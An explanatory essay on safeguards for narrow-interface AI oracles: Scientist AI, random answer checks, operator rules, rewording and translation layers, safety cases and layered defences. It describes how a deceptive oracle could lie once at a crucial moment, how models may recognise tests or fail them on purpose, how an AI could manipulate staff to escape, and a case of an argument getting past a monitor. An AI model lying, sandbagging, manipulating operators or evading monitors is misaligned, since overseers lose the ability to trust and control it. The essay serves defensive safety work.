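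The laws also exempt some uses of AI inside the companies that build it. California's SB 1119 exempts employers that provide a chatbot to their own staff, and the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is released or put to use. Those exemptions make sense for consumer laws, but a developer's own staff are often the first people to talk to a new model, before anybody knows how it behaves, and some of them can connect it to the internet.

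## Which other safeguards does a narrow interface need?

A narrow interface needs other safeguards because the permitted channel can still carry a wrong answer or a persuasive one. The safeguards differ by type of failure, and only one of those in the table is in regular use.

| What can still go wrong | Safeguard | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has aims of its own | An AI that predicts without having goals | In development |
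| An answer has a hidden flaw | Checks on a random sample, or a separate system that answers the same question | Proposed for oracles |
| An honest answer helps an attacker | A limit on who may ask | Supported by proofs about simple games |
| The AI persuades an operator | Rules for staff, and a weaker model that rewords messages | Proposed |
| Users gradually stop overruling the AI | Caps and resets | Studied in a mathematical model |
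| The AI requests a forbidden action | Verified software | Proved for one small program |
| An answer is too long for people to check | Proofs that a program checks | In regular use |

### An AI that predicts without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have intelligence but no goals and could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

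The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and gives each one a weight that depends on how well it fits and how short it is. An inference machine then combines the theories' predictions. Suppose a theory with a weight of 80% gives a drug a 0.9 chance of working, and a rival with a weight of 20% gives it a 0.2 chance. The combined prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The machine keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan across several of them.

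The preference for short theories should also keep hidden goals out. A theory that takes 10 more bits to describe starts with 1/1,024 of the weight, and describing an agent with its own plans would take far more than 10. But this argument applies only to the theories. In practice a neural network has to approximate the calculation, and the network might acquire goals in some other way.

Another safeguard is to change how the training data is written. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives from it. Scientist AI's data would keep what people say separate from what is true. If a company's website says that a bridge is safe, the data would record only that the company wrote this. The AI would have to estimate whether the bridge is safe, and might conclude that the company's wish to avoid repairs explains the statement better than the bridge being safe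 does. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for converting data this way, but don't give a finished method.

The same paper adds a check before the system releases an answer. The system estimates the odds of harm if it gives the answer and compares them with the odds if it says nothing. For example, if the odds of an accident are 1 to 999 when the AI stays silent and 1 to 499 when people read its answer, the answer roughly doubles the odds. The designers decide in advance how large an increase to allow.

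Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R.

When all possible systems are grouped by their training score, R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous system would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones.

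R is arguably small because serious harm would require the AI to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If a plan needed 20 such errors and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But a hidden goal could cause all 20 at once. The counterargument is that training never rewards the AI for the effects of its answers, so the AI has no reason to favour such a goal. That makes a small C plausible, but only experiments can show whether it is small enough.

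The proof doesn't cover harm from a single honest mistake, misuse of correct answers, or dangers that the data don't reveal. A narrow interface could reduce the remaining risk, since a plan that needs 50 misleading answers fails if the operators ask only 20 questions.

Scientist AI is still at an early stage. LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation developing it, announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In July, it had reported a gift of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. LawZero needs these resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. It expects the finished system to act as a guardrail for AI agents, checking their proposed actions for danger. The 2025 plan was to start by adapting an existing language model for this job. That would be quicker, but such a model has already learned to imitate people.

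### Does an oracle without goals still need alignment?

An oracle needs less alignment than an agent, but it still needs some. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong described a tension between getting an AI to behave safely and checking that it will. Safe behaviour is much easier to teach through rewards than to write down as a precise goal. But people can check whether an AI is following a precise goal far more easily than they can interpret what rewards have taught it.

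Even accuracy can be a dangerous goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle which maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. For example, an oracle that forecasts a city's traffic would make fewer mistakes if the city closed all but one of its roads. Scientist AI avoids this incentive by learning from a fixed set of data, so nothing it causes later can improve its training score.

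Defining harm still requires human value judgments. The 2025 proposal would have the guardrail check an action against every plausible reading of a safety rule and block it if it probably violates at least one. One reading of the rule "don't injure patients" forbids surgery, because surgeons cut people open. A guardrail that applied this reading would block much good medicine, but one that ignored unusual readings might miss a real danger. People with different values will disagree about where to set the threshold for blocking an action.

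Users can also turn an oracle into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks the oracle what an agent would do next to achieve a certain goal, then carries out each answer. The combined system would pursue that goal even though the oracle itself still has none. An interface that allows only a few questions a day, and only from people, would make such a program much less useful.

### Catching answers with hidden flaws

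Armstrong's random checks suit questions that people could answer themselves with enough time. The operators pick the sample only after the oracle has answered, because otherwise it might predict which answers they will check and make only those honest.

Checking a thousand of an oracle's answers helps operators estimate its trustworthiness, but the number of errors they could miss grows with the number of questions people ask. Suppose all thousand answers are correct. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The operators can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 30 errors in 10,000 answers.

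A deceptive oracle may need to lie only once. If it lies once in 10,000 answers and the operators check 1,000 of them at random, they have a 90% chance of missing the lie. They would have to check 9,500 answers for a 95% chance of finding it. Random checks are much better at measuring how often a system makes ordinary mistakes than at catching one that lies only at a crucial moment.

The operators could also check every answer that would lead to an irreversible step. The oracle wouldn't benefit from guessing which answers those are, but people would have to do the most important work themselves. Models that recognise tests also weaken random checking, because they could answer honestly whenever a question looks like one that people can check.

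When people can't answer a question themselves, they can put it to several separate oracles and compare the answers. A lie would then go unnoticed only if all the oracles chose the same one. With 1,000 possible answers, two oracles that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only once in 999 cases. But if the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", there is just one wrong answer, so two lying oracles will always agree. A very short list of answers therefore makes this safeguard much weaker, even though it protects people from persuasion. For some questions, the operators could avoid this problem by having a program compare the oracles' detailed calculations and report only whether they match.

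The calculation also assumes that the oracles choose independently. Two copies of one model would probably produce the same lie, and models that learned from the same text may make the same mistakes. Armstrong therefore wanted oracles with different designs and goals, but he considered checks and balances in general too uncertain to rely on.

### Honest answers to the wrong people

A correct answer can do harm if an attacker receives it. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. But when a user wanted to prepare for such treatment from a coworker, the model listed tactics to watch for. Anyone who wanted to use those tactics could get the list by pretending to be the victim.

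A small game shows why a cleverer answer doesn't always solve this. A defender and her rival each choose one of two places to look for a treasure. If only one picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise they get ½ each. Without advice, each can expect ½. If an AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected share rises to ¾, because her rival still guesses wrong half the time. If the AI tells both, they go to the same place and get ½ each, so she gains nothing from the advice.

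The paper also proves a more general result about a broad class of contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at calculating can use it to work out his. Most questions people ask an AI aren't contests of this kind, and in some that are, the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows. But when an AI can't tell the two sides apart, limiting who may ask can protect the defender where giving the AI better intentions would not.

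### Rules for the people who talk to the AI

Somebody has to be the first to talk to a new model, before anybody knows how persuasive it is. A developer could restrict this job to a few dedicated operators who cannot change code, access rights or the model's files. Automated tests and weaker AI systems would examine the model before the operators talked to it.

The operators would work in pairs, preferably with very different backgrounds, because an argument that persuades one may not persuade the other. In a stricter arrangement, only one operator converses with the model, a partner must approve each reply before the first sees it, and the two don't talk to each other directly. The developer would screen all operators for good psychological health and might prefer people who have put little about themselves online. It would never transfer them to a job with access to the model's files or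 influence over the company's direction.

Operators would also have time limits, such as one message every four minutes and an hour's break after each hour. That still allows 15 messages an hour. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's opinions considerably in about six exchanges, so this limit wouldn't stop a system like those from persuading an operator. It would mainly give the operator time to think and the partner time to notice a change. Taking away the operators' other access seems more useful, because it still works after the AI has persuaded one of them.

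These rules rest on assumptions that may be wrong:

- Neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation. If they could, many simpler defences would become possible.
- Persuasion takes time. The rules offer little protection if ten well-chosen words can make a person do almost anything.
- Persuasion isn't contagious. An operator who has given in doesn't acquire the AI's ability to win over other people.

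The assumption about contagion, that an operator would need an AI's abilities to persuade a colleague, is the least convincing. People persuade their colleagues every day with ordinary arguments.

Researchers could test the rules by training a strong model to steer conversations with a weaker model that stands in for the operator. But the strong model would probably find strange inputs that work on language models and not on people. Now that AI systems can out-persuade human experts, experiments with human operators would be more informative, as long as participants risk nothing worse than losing a bonus.

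### Rewording, and a language nobody can read

The developer could also place a weaker model between the AI and the operator to reword each message while keeping its meaning. It could reword the operator's questions too, so that they reveal less about the person asking. Rewording would destroy many messages hidden in the choice of words, and it could remove flattery.

Rewording would do much less against false claims. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* points out that deception works through a message's meaning, which rewording preserves. A faithful rewording would also keep all the factual claims, which seemed to account for most of the persuasive effect in the persuasion experiments. The paper therefore proposes having another system question the AI and ask it to support its claims.

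The developer also shouldn't train the AI on people's reactions to the reworded messages, because the AI might learn to write messages that still manipulate people after rewording.

A stricter rule would allow the AI to produce only mathematical proofs, code or scientific text. Machine-checked proofs are the safest of these. Code can do damage when somebody runs it, and a scientific article is still prose that can mislead its readers.

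A more unusual idea is to train a scientific AI in a language that its operators can't read. The suggested language is Sumerian, which died out about 4,000 years ago. Probably fewer than 1,000 people understand it fluently. A less capable model would translate the AI's output into English only if it was about a permitted subject, such as medical research. The AI would then have to trick the translator before it could manipulate the operators. If the AI escaped, it would have more difficulty persuading people online, and modern texts in Sumerian would look very suspicious.

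Surviving Sumerian texts include laws and literature but nothing about modern chemistry, so a machine would have to translate a large scientific library into a language that lacks the necessary words. A small project has produced reasonable translations from Sumerian into English, but translating into Sumerian is harder. Latin or an invented language might be more practical.

Like the rewording model, the translator would pass on a false claim about a drug, because the claim is still about medicine. The operators couldn't check the translation because they couldn't read the original. An AI that escaped to the internet could probably learn English there. The idea is at best an extra layer of protection for systems near human level, and it isn't intended for a superintelligence.

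### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that using a particular AI system in a particular setting won't create an unacceptable risk. It begins with a specific claim, such as the example in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that a model has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying itself out of the company. The developer then argues separately that the model won't escape by hacking and that it won't escape by manipulating employees.

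The developer might argue that the model isn't capable of manipulation. The paper's sample standard is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each test task. Even if the model never succeeds, meeting this standard takes about 4,600 attempts per task, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ is about 1%. Realistic tests need human participants, and the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had only 6,923 participants in total.

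Passing that test wouldn't establish the one-in-a-million claim. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and makes 1,000 attempts in a year, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once that year. The developer would also have to show that the model rarely tries or that something else usually stops it.

The paper argued in 2025 that developers could still rely on their models not being good enough at manipulating people. That is harder to defend now that AI systems have beaten expert persuaders, although changing someone's mind about the monarchy is easier than getting an employee to break a security rule. A model might also fail tests on purpose. Testers can look for this by adding random noise to the model's internal numbers. The noise should steadily worsen the results of a model that lacks an ability, but it may at first improve the results of one that is hiding it.

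Alternatively, the developer can argue that its safeguards would stop a capable model. To test this, testers train a substitute model to manipulate people as well as it can, then try it on participants who have the same safeguards as the staff. The results apply to the company only if the participants are as easy to persuade as the most easily persuaded employee and the substitute is at least as manipulative as the real model. Participants who know the purpose of the experiment may be unusually careful, which would make the safeguards look better than they are.

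A narrow interface makes such a test more reliable because there are fewer channels to reproduce. Testers can copy a text window with ten permitted answers almost exactly, but they can't easily copy a year of daily work with an AI colleague. The argument still fails once the real model is better at manipulation than any substitute the testers can build.

For such a model, the developer would have to show that it wouldn't try to manipulate anyone. Testers can set traps that tempt it to misbehave, but Armstrong expected these to be nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise them. If manipulation appears to become rarer during training, the model may only have learned to hide it. The theorem about Scientist AI is meant to provide better evidence, but it applies only to systems built that way. The paper concludes that current evidence can't support this argument for highly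 capable models.

### How much protection do several layers give?

Each of these safeguards can fail, so developers would want to use several together. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are independent, a given failure has a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three.

But if one administrator can switch off all three safeguards, and the AI has a one-in-ten chance of persuading that person to do so, the overall chance of failure is about one in ten. Adding a fourth safeguard under the same administrator's control would barely reduce it.

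Safeguards can also fail together even if nobody switches them off. If a monitor, a rewording model and a second oracle are all versions of the same language model, the same bad argument could get past all of them, as one from Mythos 5 got past Anthropic's monitor. A simple block on outgoing traffic adds more protection than another language model would, because it fails for different reasons.

The developer could require two administrators to agree before anyone switches off a safeguard. If the AI has an independent one-in-ten chance of persuading each of them, it persuades both only one time in a hundred. But suppose whichever administrator is persuaded always wins over the other. The AI then has to persuade only one of the two, and its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, nearly twice the risk with a single administrator. The two should therefore decide separately, and at least one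 of them should have no contact with the AI.
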